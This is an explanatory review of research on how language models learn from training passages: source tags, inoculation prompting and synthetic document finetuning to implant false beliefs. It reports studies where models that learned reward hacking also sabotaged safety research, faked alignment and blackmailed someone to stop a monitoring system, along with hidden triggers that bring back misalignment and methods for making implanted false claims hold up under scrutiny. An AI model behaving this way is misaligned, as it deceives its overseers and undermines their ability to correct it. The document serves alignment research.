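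A bigger difficulty is that alignment comes close to restating the effect. By the first formula, saying that the trusted tag's gradients align better with the questions is nearly the same as saying that the first step of training on its definitions will help more. This leaves unexplained why stage one produces the alignment. The researchers suggest that it comes from a known bias of training with small batches, which favours weights at which different batches produce similar updates. The effect weakens with larger batches, which fits this idea, but accuracy also fell generally, so they don't treat this explanation as settled.

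### Storing a definition and finding it again

Under the second proposed mechanism, selective retrieval, the model learns the definitions behind both tags equally well but uses them differently when answering questions. It would store definitions in slightly different ways depending on their tag. In stage one, it would learn that retrieving the trusted tag's definitions helps with questions and that retrieving the others doesn't. In stage two, it would store new definitions like the old ones with the same tag, and so keep retrieving only the trusted kind.

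To test this, the researchers gave the model questions about aliases from stage one and trained a probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to predict which tag each alias's definition had carried. When definitions used the usual order of tag, alias, name, the probe did no better than guessing and couldn't detect whether an alias had ever had a definition. The probe succeeded when the order was alias, tag, name.

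The order probably matters because a model that reads the alias first has to predict the tag from it, and so learns to associate the two. In the usual order, the tag comes first, so the model doesn't have to predict it from the alias. But the effect on learning appears in both orders, including the one where the probe fails. So the model is unlikely to be retrieving an alias's bad source at question time and then suppressing what it learned about the alias. In a later summary, Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this explanation, selective retrieval, "wrong / incomplete as stated".

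A simpler version of this view is still possible, in which the model always reads from where the trusted tag's definitions are stored and gets only noise when an alias has no definition there. It would then need no record of the tag. The researchers consider this plausible, but they find it odd that the probe couldn't distinguish retrieving noise from retrieving a definition.

A failed probe is only moderate evidence that the tag left no trace, because the information could be present in a form that a simple classifier can't read. But probes can recover other facts about an alias's history, such as when the model learned about it. *Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of aliases, one after another. A probe could then tell aliases in the first set from those in the last with over 90% accuracy. In a two-set version,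 after some further training, the model itself could report which set an alias came from about 80% of the time. Because this information is easy to find, the failure to find any trace of the tag is slightly stronger evidence that there is none.

*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026), which also used two stages but studied facts without tags, suggests that retrieval deserves more attention. In the first stage, one model read invented capitals only in statements such as "The capital of A is B", while another read them in five forms, including questions and commands. Both then trained on the same new capitals, written only as statements. Both answered almost perfectly when the prompt was worded like those statements. When the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", a form neither model had seen, the first model named the new capital 0% of the time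 and the second 97.7%.

A fact can be in the weights and still seem missing, depending on what the model learned earlier. The same could be true of the untrusted tag's definitions. The alias experiment found a gap with two kinds of question, which makes a quirk of wording less likely. But this result doesn't show that the missing knowledge was never stored. Jang and colleagues found that earlier training can also affect the learning itself. While the model trained on the new capitals, they altered its internal state just before the answer. They made no change during testing, and the model could then give the capitals in response to a form of prompt that had previously failed. Storage and retrieval may therefore be less separate than the two hypotheses suggest.

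### Do the tags come to mean "true" and "false"?

One possible explanation requires no special mechanism. In stage one, the model may have learned that the trusted tag means "is" and the untrusted tag means "is not". In stage two, it would then have learned that bgn is Darwin and that qwe is not Curie, and its answers would follow from those two facts.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this view useful but incomplete. Knowing what a tag means helps a model interpret a passage in its context, but it doesn't necessarily change how training on that passage updates the weights, because nothing in training rewards a different update.

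A small experiment in a footnote supports their caution. They skipped stage one and trained a model on the stage-two definitions alone, with "is" and "is not" in place of the random tags. The model learned the "is" statements better when tested on who an alias was, but not when tested on attributes, such as the country where the person lived. Plain English negation must have been very common in the pretraining data, yet it produced a gap on only one kind of question, while the random tags had produced a gap on both after gaining a track record in stage one.

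### Marks of reliability inside the prompt

Several later experiments show how readily models learn how much to trust a mark, although in all of them the mark stays in the prompt. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which the note "(Reward: 5)" always appeared beside the right option. When they moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option at least 97% of the time. A nonsense word, "Florp", worked just as well as "Reward". Without the note, the models still got 72% to 78% of the questions right on average, so an ordinary test would not have revealed that they relied on it.

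As in the alias experiment, models followed a note more often when it had marked the right answer more reliably in training. On a set of science questions, one model followed a misleading note 5% of the time if the note had marked the right answer in half the training examples, and 95% of the time if it had done so in all of them.

Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to accept whatever fact appeared in its prefix. They included some documents with true facts in the prefix so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the prefix as a sign that the text after it was false.

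Models seem much worse at using a source's track record when they are only told about it. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), researchers told two models that a predictor with a given accuracy had chosen a particular answer. Both models moved substantially towards that answer even when the stated accuracy was 25%, which is no better than chance, or 0%, which means the answer must be wrong. The shift was larger at 1% than at 5%. The models in these experiments differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that telling a model that a source is unreliable works much less well than training in which the source turns out to be wrong.

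### From random strings to real sources

Nobody appears to have repeated the two-stage experiment on real web text or with a model of current size. All the evidence on implicit meta-learning in language models comes from small artificial datasets, mostly of one-line definitions, and from models with at most 7 billion parameters. Krasheninnikov and colleagues list this among their main limitations. If the effect keeps growing with model size, it should be stronger in today's models, but that is a guess based on a few small models.

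It is also harder to learn which sources to believe from real training data. In the main experiment, every definition carried a tag that was never wrong, and five questions about each alias let the model check it. Web pages in an ordinary training set often have no label for their source, so a model has to recognize the source from style and content. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy for language models, adds that models often don't see several documents at once during training, let alone several on the same subject. The recent models it tested did poorly at ignoring information in the prompt from plainly untrustworthy sources.

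Developers who put web addresses in front of training documents supply the missing source labels. Researchers could therefore test this view directly by taking a model trained with addresses and training it further on new claims, some placed after the address of a reference work and others after that of a gossip site. They would then ask the model about the claims with no address in the prompt. The published studies of training with addresses measured general test scores and steering instead.

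If the effect does occur at scale, it needn't favour the truth, since false text can also help a model predict other text. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, neither labelled. A model that copied the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. A model with 86 million parameters gave it 59% when the errors were random and 49% when they all followed one false rule.

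Ordinary training therefore protects slightly against scattered mistakes but, in most of these tests, not at all against mistakes that agree with one another. Marks of reliability could make a model more vulnerable to mistakes that agree. When websites repeat the same conspiracy theory, a model can use the text of one to predict the text of others very well, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that such material could teach it to trust the wrong sources.

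## The view that a prefix can keep a trait from spreading

Developers often want a model to learn one thing from a passage without learning another. A set of coding answers might teach good Python along with a habit of cheating on tests. Knowing which sources to trust doesn't help much, because the wanted and unwanted traits are in the same document. On the confinement view, a prefix that already explains the unwanted trait lets the model learn the rest without adopting that trait in general.

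### Tags for good and bad sentences

This approach began with attempts to handle toxic pretraining text without discarding it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. An automatic classifier scored every sentence for toxicity, and the researchers put a tag meaning "good" or "bad" in front of each one. In separate experiments they tagged sentences containing personal information, such as email addresses, and lines of Python that broke the language's style guide.

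They then had the toxicity model write 4,096 short texts, each starting after the good tag. The texts had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for texts from a model trained in the ordinary way. Tagging balanced clean output and general ability better than the other methods they tried, including leaving out the worst documents. It also worked much better when the tags were there from the start of pretraining than when they appeared only near the end.

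However, the good tag came before every one of those texts, so the result doesn't show what the model would write without a tag. It shows that tags can steer a model, much as a Wikipedia address made the MeCo model's output less toxic.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) marked harmful passages with a single tag when training a model with 1.7 billion parameters. As the model writes, a search procedure favours continuations after which the model is unlikely to produce the tag. Attempts to get harmful output from the model succeeded 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8%. But the researchers had also filtered the training data, rewritten harmful pages as educational ones, and added examples of refusals, so we can't tell from these figures how much the tag contributed. They also found that a model that learns the tag only in finetuning tends to lose the association after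 further finetuning on harmless data. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) also uses this kind of tag to steer the model as it writes.

Tagging requires a classifier that can sort good text from bad, while inoculation prompting requires only a description of what is wrong with the text. People then use the model without that description in the prompt.

### Spanish answers in capital letters

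Two teams tested this idea at the same time in 2025 and published it under the same name. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give the clearest example in *Inoculation Prompting*. They took short maths questions and rewrote the answers in Spanish and in capital letters, keeping them correct. When they finetuned GPT-4.1 on this data, it learned both traits and also showed them in ordinary conversation.

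They then repeated the training with the same questions and answers, but added "You always speak in Spanish" as a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. When tested without that prompt, the new model replied in English, still often in capitals, although every answer in its finetuning data was in Spanish. Training with an instruction about capital letters instead produced a model that wrote in Spanish with almost no capitals.

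The method also worked when the traits came in separate examples. After finetuning on answers that were half Spanish and half French, the model replied in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the researchers put the Spanish instruction before only the Spanish answers during finetuning, the model reliably replied in French.

### One instruction against several kinds of bad behaviour

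In 2025, Betley and colleagues finetuned models to write insecure code without warning the user, and found that the models also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

Tan and colleagues tried to prevent emergent misalignment by finetuning with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." They used it with insecure code, examples of reward hacking, and a new dataset of unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Without the prompt, finetuning on the unpopular tastes also produced some emergent misalignment, even though such tastes aren't evil. The prompt greatly reduced emergent misalignment in all three cases.

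The inoculated models still showed the narrow behaviour from their training data, such as writing insecure code, even without the instruction. That makes sense if the instruction accounted for malice but the models still learned the coding habit as usual. Inoculation is therefore not enough for a developer who also wants secure code.

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from about 7% of answers to between 0.2% and 0.3%. Two of the models had been through pretraining meant to make them better behaved, which had no measurable effect on how well the inoculation worked.

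Tan and colleagues also tested a hidden trigger. In half of 12,000 examples, the user's message contained a special string and the answer contained insecure code, while the other half had secure code and no string. A model finetuned on this data behaved badly whenever the string appeared. Inoculation largely prevented this even when the instruction mentioned only "an unusual token", so developers would need to suspect that there was a trigger but wouldn't need to know what it was.

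### Instructing a model to misbehave

The other team, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), asked in *Inoculation Prompting* whether a model could still learn a useful skill from flawed examples. In their main experiment, they finetuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2 model on coding problems whose answers all hard-coded the result that a visible test expected. They counted a program as correct only if it also passed two hidden tests.

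The instruction added in training asked for this kind of cheating. With two of the four wordings the researchers tried, the finetuned model solved more problems properly than it had before finetuning, even though none of the finetuning examples contained an honest solution. They think it picked up Python syntax and the habit of following instructions from the examples of cheating. When half the examples were honest, the model improved with all four wordings.

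They tested three more unwanted traits. The first was reliance on a false pattern in restaurant reviews. Reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings in training but tended to have low ones in the test. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to this pattern. The second was flattery, as a model trained only on examples where the user was correct learned to agree with users who were incorrect. The third was abuse, tested with replies that the researchers had selected from a Reddit forum for being both persuasive and toxic. Four of five instructions reduced the abuse.

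Before any finetuning, Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each candidate instruction brought out the unwanted trait. They then calculated the correlation between this and how well the instruction prevented the trait when used in training. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 would mean none.

| Unwanted trait | Model | Wording of one instruction | Correlation |
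|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on coding tests | Mixtral Instruct | "Your code should only work on the provided test case" | 0.57 |
| Agreeing with wrong answers | Gemma 2B Instruct | "Behave as if the above solution is correct." | 0.57 |
| Rating reviews by ambiance | Llama 3 8B Instruct | "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." | 0.90 |
| Abusive replies | Qwen 2 7B base | "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post" | 0.69 |

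This gives developers an easy but not very reliable way to choose an instruction. In the flattery experiment, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective. In preliminary trials, inoculation against cheating and abuse also seemed to weaken as training went on. The researchers suspect that training overwrites the model's original understanding of the instruction.

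*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* assesses the flattery result less favourably. To be useful, a model should not only stop agreeing with a false claim but also give the right answer. On a version of the maths task rebuilt to rule out shortcuts, inoculation rarely led the model to correct the user.

### Permission to cheat in reinforcement learning

These experiments all finetuned models on fixed sets of examples. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score, which can include cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied such cheating at Anthropic in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), using coding tasks that allowed it. As *Shallow Beliefs* recounts, models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to be better aligned than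 they were.

The remedy was to add a few words to the prompt. *Shallow Beliefs*, which reuses these additions, gives an example telling the model that its only goal is to pass the tests and that reward hacking counts as aligned behaviour in this case. The models still cheated during training, but the cheating no longer led to much other misaligned behaviour. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) put the reduction in emergent misalignment at 75% to 90%.

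The usual explanation is that learning to cheat also moves a model towards a character that behaves badly in other ways, presumably because pretraining text links cheating on a task with other bad conduct. If the instruction permits the cheating, a well-behaved assistant could do it too, so training need not strengthen the bad character.

*Shallow Beliefs* reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers made the tests for 103 coding problems incorrect and told the model about ways to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly 100% of the time. The researchers then tested the models in situations where they could, for example, blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague. Models trained with the extra instruction scored about as well as models that had never learned to cheat.

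The same researchers tried delivering the message in advance by finetuning the model on their documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. They then ran the reinforcement learning without the instruction. The model approved of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning, and rated its own cheating more favourably. But it ended up more misaligned than models that had neither the documents nor the instruction. On a scale where higher is worse, its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while those models scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

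This counts against the idea that the instruction works by changing what the model associates with cheating. If it did, a model that already associated cheating with acceptable behavior should have been protected too. The researchers reply that the documents were enough to change the model's answers but too few to undo an association formed over all of pretraining. They support this by showing that similar documents could create a new association. A model trained on documents describing reward hackers as judging actions by their consequences began to reason that way after it learned to cheat. Another possible explanation is that the instruction helps partly because it is absent after training, while the effect of the documents remains in the weights.

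Other results in reinforcement learning are mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters cheated on arithmetic puzzles nearly 100% of the time when the prompt included an extra line, and almost never once the researchers removed it. According to *Shallow Beliefs*, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation in their own replication. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work by Wong and colleagues in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking. The same paper notes that Anthropic has described using the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

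### Why asking for a trait might prevent it

Tan and colleagues explain inoculation in terms of surprise. Suppose a training answer begins with "PRIMERO", Spanish for "first". With no instruction, the model is most likely to produce an English word with ordinary capitalization, so both the Spanish and the capitals are surprising. After the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model is already likely to produce "Primero", and only the capitals remain to be learned.

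We can estimate the size of this effect roughly, because training pushes towards a token in proportion to one minus its probability. If we treat the language of the answer as a single choice, and the instruction raises the probability of Spanish from 1% to 99%, the push towards Spanish falls from 0.99 to 0.01. The remaining pressure to change the weights is small, and nearly all of it concerns capital letters.

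Tan and colleagues looked for this in a small Qwen model by tracking the probability of sample answers under a neutral prompt. When they inoculated Spanish, capitalized English answers quickly became very likely, while the probability of Spanish answers without capitals soon levelled off.

The researchers also created an expectation from scratch by training the model to write in capitals after "You are Alice." and in Spanish after "You are Bob." They then finetuned it on capitalized Spanish answers with one of these lines in front. The line about Bob kept Spanish from spreading about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, even though it doesn't mention the language. The line about Alice was much less effective against capitals, and the researchers don't know why.

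The best counterexample is in the paper by Wichers and colleagues. None of the inoculation prompts in their main experiment made Qwen 2 cheat before finetuning, probably because it was a base model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, but training with those prompts still reduced cheating. Similarly, a worked example of cheating did not make Mixtral cheat but worked well as an inoculation. So the instruction doesn't always have to make the trait likely before training.

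Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, suggest how a prefix could keep a trait from spreading. Early in training, the model may learn to connect the trait with the instruction. Once that connection is strong enough, the instruction is enough to produce the trait, so training no longer pushes the model to learn it more generally. The connection becomes strong enough sooner if the instruction is relevant to the trait. The model would then have learned the trait, but only as something to do after that instruction.

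A member of the Wichers team proposed a different explanation in the online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*. The team's original theory was that matching the instruction to the behaviour would keep the model obedient, since it would be doing what it was told. The team member now thinks the instruction makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training on that data doesn't strengthen the bad character. This fits the finding that "You are a malicious, evil assistant" worked with answers about recorder solos, which are much milder than the prompt would lead one to expect.

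These explanations may also help explain a puzzle that Mallen, another member of the team, pointed out. General permission to cheat has worked well in reinforcement learning, whereas the best prompts for finetuning specify the exact kind of cheating. A likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers with the instruction in its context, so the instruction has already made those answers fairly likely. In finetuning, the answers come from another source, and a vague instruction may leave much of their content unexplained.

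### Wanted traits that disappear as well

Inoculation often weakens the learning of other traits in the data, which suggests that it does more than remove the pressure to learn the unwanted one. Even in the first experiment with GPT-4.1, inoculating against Spanish made the model somewhat worse at learning to use capitals.

Riché and Warncke examined this in seven experiments based on the two original papers. In one, they trained a Qwen model to answer in French and be playful, with an instruction that asked for a playful response. When they tested the model without the instruction, it was less playful but also used less French. Their version of the Spanish and capitals experiment also suppressed both traits, although Tan and colleagues had seen no such loss with a Qwen model.

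They think two things are happening at once. One is real inoculation, which mainly affects the trait the instruction describes. The other is that the model ties everything it learns to whatever text is always present in training, even irrelevant text. In some of their experiments, testing with a different neutral system prompt from the one used in training was enough to reduce the measured misalignment.

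To weaken the second effect, Riché and Warncke replaced the fixed instruction with thousands of rewordings. The wanted trait usually came back, at least in part, but in most experiments the unwanted one did too. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the pattern was clear enough across experiments to show that some of inoculation's apparent success comes from the mismatch between training and testing. They still believe that most of the effect is real inoculation when the method works well. The experiment with 6.9-billion-parameter models is consistent with this, since relevant prompts reduced misalignment more than placebo prompts did.

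They raise another problem that affects several of the published results. Some instructions describe everything the data teaches. If the data contains bad medical advice and the instruction asks for such advice, the model can do well in training without changing much. It then looks well behaved because training barely changed it.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, found a better remedy than rewording. They assumed that developers could identify a few clean examples, which showed the wanted trait without the unwanted one. In their main experiments, these were 5% of the data. They repeated the clean examples until these made up a quarter of training, and gave them varied prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait. All other examples had the usual inoculation prompt.

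The model was therefore trained directly to show one trait without the other. Across six combinations of models and traits, this method preserved more of the wanted trait on average than ordinary inoculation did, and it reduced the unwanted trait in all six. Most of the work is in making sure that the clean examples are clean. When bad examples were mixed in with them, the unwanted trait returned substantially, but wrongly labelling clean examples as bad did little harm.

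### Bad behaviour that returns under similar prompts

If a model has learned to show a trait after a certain instruction, that instruction should bring the trait back. It does, and so do prompts that merely resemble it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) finetuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt in front. The model behaved well on the usual test questions when it had no system prompt, but gave a substantial share of misaligned answers when the system prompt was "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". With the same prompt, neither ordinary GPT-4.1 nor a version finetuned on secure code did so.

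In one experiment, the researchers mixed 90 questions and answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a favourite composer (Wagner), with 3,000 harmless examples. All 90 questions ask for an unusual answer format. Without inoculation, the finetuned model called itself Hitler in 31% of replies when a question asked for that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the prompt, four never claimed to be Hitler and three did so at most 1% of the time. One failed completely, and the researchers left it out of further tests.

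With the training prompt restored, the remaining models claimed to be Hitler nearly every time. Inoculation had made the trait rarer without the prompt but far more common with it. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also led models to claim to be Hitler in a substantial share of replies, although it forbids what the training prompt requested. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0% to 90% depending on the model. These models seem to have tied the trait to the training prompt's wording and general shape at least as much as to its meaning.

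A different inoculation prompt, an instruction to give answers that a well-known 20th-century person might have given, worked much better. It suppressed the Hitler persona in every run, and only prompts very similar to it brought the persona back. Dubiński and colleagues therefore warn against treating either outcome as typical.

Like inoculation, diluting bad data with good can hide a trait behind a trigger, even when no one has added an instruction. In the same paper, a model finetuned on a mixture of harmless recipes and poisonous fish recipes gave good answers to ordinary questions but sometimes gave bad ones when the question mentioned fishing.

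These experiments trained the model on answers it had not written, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own answers. So the researchers also had GPT-4.1 write obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then finetuned it on them. Afterward, prompts similar or opposite to the training prompt produced no misalignment. The exact training prompt still produced misalignment in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training data. Of two other models trained on their own answers, one improved considerably and the other not at all. In a separate test that used answers written by another model, adding that model's reasoning to the training data reduced the problem but did not end it. These results suggest that Anthropic's use of the method may leave fewer hidden triggers than the finetuning experiments do, though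 it probably still leaves some.

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present during the test. That would be surprising if the prompt's only effect were to make the model show the trait only when the prompt is present.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues turned the problem into a possible safeguard. They trained models to show the unwanted trait only when the prompt contained both the request and a particular password. The models showed much less of the trait when given a wrong password, so a developer could in principle limit it by removing the password from users' messages.

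### Traits that no prompt brings out

Some traits are hard to inoculate against because no instruction will make the model show them. A model trained to be safe may refuse to write hate speech no matter how the prompt is worded, and a model can't perform a skill it hasn't learned.

Riché and colleagues replaced the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be trained separately and removed later. They first trained one adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait. They then attached it to the model, froze it, and trained a second adapter on the data that contains both traits. Finally, they removed the first adapter and kept the second. The logic is the same as with an instruction. The frozen adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, so training pushes the second adapter less toward it.

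The researchers tested this with French written in a cipher that shifts the first letter of each word by seven places, the second by eight, and so on, so "chat" ("cat") becomes "jpjd". They wanted the model to learn to answer in French without learning the cipher, from data that contained no readable French. An instruction to use the cipher did not work as an inoculation, because the model couldn't follow it. With the frozen adapter, the model learned to answer in French and did not reliably pick up the cipher. Adapters also worked against hate speech in a model that refused to produce it on request, and partly against flattery in a base model.

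In three further experiments, the researchers tried to bring the unwanted trait back with prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or concerned the same subject. These often worked on models inoculated by prompt. With the basic adapter, neither the researchers nor an automated search found any new triggers. One would hope for this result, because what the model could have tied the trait to is no longer there.

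The adapter has to carry the right trait. One with random weights of the same overall size made no difference, and one trained on an unrelated trait helped only a little. This is good evidence for the explanation based on surprise, because the benefit depended mainly on whether the adapter already supplied the unwanted trait during training.

It is less clear that adapters are better overall. Across nine experiments, they were best at keeping one trait while suppressing the other, but the results were too uncertain to show how large the advantage is. The basic adapter kept less of the wanted trait than an inoculation prompt did. Versions that adjust the adapters' strength at each token kept more of it, but some of the hidden triggers came back.

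## The view that the passage is learned whatever stands before it

Inoculation relies on a prefix that makes the unwanted part of a passage unsurprising to the model. According to the indifference view, few prefixes do this for a factual claim, so the model learns a claim that appears often and consistently, however developers present it.

Suppose a model is trained on thousands of passages that call Ilse Varga a thief, each preceded by a note that the passage is false. The next word is still "thief" every time, so giving it a low probability because of the note would only raise the loss. The model could lower its loss by learning to expect "thief" only after such a note, but it could also do so by learning that Varga is a thief, and nothing in the loss favours the first solution.

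The main evidence comes from Slocum and colleagues, who used synthetic document finetuning to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The claims ranged from plausible to absurd. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others gave a false version of a recent event covered in its training data. Some were subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The rest were blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

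### Testing whether a model believes a claim

A model may repeat a claim without believing it. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* argues that measurement is the core problem in this kind of research, because language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than clear-cut beliefs that researchers can look up. Slocum and colleagues therefore tested each implanted claim in three ways.

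They began with tasks that depend on the claim without mentioning it. They asked the model that had learned that cakes should be baked at 450°F to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at that temperature. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one.

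They also pressured the model by telling it that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense, by asking it to find the error in a text that stated the claim, and by having a second model argue against it over four turns. In their hardest question format, the model read full accounts of both the true and false versions, then chose between them.

Finally, they trained probes on the model's activations for ordinary true and false statements and checked how these probes classified the implanted claim.

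Most claims, except the blatantly false ones, did well on all three kinds of test. The model taught a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet recognized it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Extra reasoning time made little difference. A Qwen model that reasoned for up to 1,200 tokens changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases.

In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and trained probes to separate true from false, testing each probe on a subject it had not seen. The result was less favorable, since the probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed all the claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events. Slocum and colleagues point out that a detectable difference needn't mean the model disbelieves a claim,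 since the synthetic documents differ from ordinary text in other ways, such as using more words that express surprise.

### A trained model and a model told to pretend

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the trained model was only pretending to believe the false account. They gave an untrained model the account in its prompt and told it to pretend that the account was true. The untrained model did this well on direct questions, but its apparent belief fell sharply when they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning. The trained model's answers barely changed under similar pressure.

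They then described situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm. For the subtle errors and the false versions of past events, the pretending model returned to the correct answer much more often than the trained one did. This would be expected if the pretending model still had the correct answer available and its instruction to pretend conflicted with its training to avoid harm. The trained model had no such conflict because it treated the false answer as true, and therefore as the safe one to give.

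Only pressure clearly separated a model with a persuasive prompt from a trained model. The prompted model did about as well on the indirect tasks, and the ordinary probes did not clearly distinguish the two either. Sutradhar and Roger trained another model to accept whatever fact stood in its prefix. It resisted challenges better than a model that merely had the fact in its prompt, but less well than a model trained on documents about that fact.

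### Famous institutions, invented ones and none

The documents in these experiments quote experts and cite institutions, most of them invented. If models learn more from sources that look reliable, replacing these names should change how much a model believes the documents. Slocum and colleagues had Claude rewrite the documents in four ways, changing as little else as possible. The first version named well-known, credible people and institutions, the second named believable fictional ones, and the third removed every name and affiliation. The fourth kept the content but replaced technical terms with everyday language.

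Models learned a claim no more firmly when famous institutions supported it than when nobody did. Rewriting the documents in everyday language did weaken belief on some tests, most of all when the model had to choose between the two full accounts. That may be only because those accounts are highly technical and so differ from the everyday wording the model was trained on. The rewriting also made the documents more generic, so the result is only weak evidence that expert-sounding prose is more persuasive.

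Models can distinguish between sources in a prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) studied prompts containing conflicting claims from different sources and found that models prefer some kinds of source to others, although repetition affects which claim they choose. The lack of an effect in training is therefore probably because a model doesn't use this ability when it learns from a document, not because it can't recognize a credible name.

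Models can also learn from documents they recognize as fake. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that models are good at spotting machine-written text and should therefore learn to update differently on real and fabricated documents. But when Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama model to rate their documents, it judged those on most subjects to be highly synthetic, and training on them still changed its beliefs. They also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining the technique, then used the technique on that model, and the implanted claims were just as strong.

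### What did make a difference

To find out what matters, Slocum and colleagues began with poor documents that contradicted one another, mentioned the claim only vaguely, and contained leftovers such as "[Name Here]". They then corrected one fault at a time. Making the documents consistent with one another and stating the claim clearly and directly each strengthened the model's belief substantially. Making the documents look more realistic helped much less.

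To test the effect of variety, the researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents but changed how many different prompts they used to generate them, down to a set that only paraphrased one account. Answers to direct questions hardly changed, but the models trained on varied documents did much better on the indirect tasks. Seeing a claim in many settings seems to teach a model to use it rather than mostly repeat it, as it does after training on paraphrases.

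Belief typically appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set several times worked about as well as using a large one, but implausible claims needed more new material. For a false claim about a programming comment, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 with the same amount of training reduced belief from 80% to 50% on open-ended questions.

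The probability that the model gave to the false answer in a two-way choice before training was the best predictor of whether it would learn the claim. This probability accounted for around 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. The model's rating of the claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 was a weaker predictor.

Presentation can still matter under the indifference view. *From Style to Facts* (2025), a large study of Google's Gemini 1.5 models, found that training on questions and answers taught facts in a much more usable form than training on articles did. In the Llama experiments, invented conversations worked as well as documents if the loss covered both sides, and less well if it covered only the assistant's replies. But these are differences in the form of the passage and in how much of it the model must predict, not in the reputation of its source.

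A model can also learn a claim without acting on it. Højmark and Scheurer of Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, describe this as one of their biggest hurdles in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (2026). Their models recalled implanted facts when asked, but often did not use them in tasks where they were relevant. Writing documents closer to the task helped. For example, a model trained on a document saying that European regulators prefer defensive programming may not recall this while reorganizing a TypeScript program, but it may if the document mentions TypeScript.

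### Warnings at the top of the document

Names inside a document are only hints about its reliability. Slocum and colleagues also tried an explicit prefix, a notice at the top of every document saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version summarized the false account and identified which parts were wrong.

Both notices weakened the model's belief in the blatant falsehoods but had little or no effect on its belief in the more plausible claims. Making the warning more conspicuous by calling each text a "fake document from Makebelievistan" did not help either. The model could interpret the notices correctly. When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, its answers cited the warning and described the documents as false.

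This is the strongest evidence for the view that a model learns a passage regardless of what precedes it, because the prefix directly contradicted the passage and the model could read the prefix. It also fits the argument about the loss, because the words in the passage stay the same even when a warning should change what a careful reader believes.

One kind of prefix that did work was a system prompt that gave the false account, labelled it false, and told the model to pretend it was true. When the researchers trained a model on conversations under this prompt and then removed it, the model did not believe the claim, however plausible it was. Conversation format alone can't explain this, because conversations with a simple falsity notice still led the model to believe the plausible claims. The same instruction to pretend was less effective above documents. It prevented belief in the blatant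 falsehoods and weakened belief in the other claims on the hardest test, but did not eliminate it.

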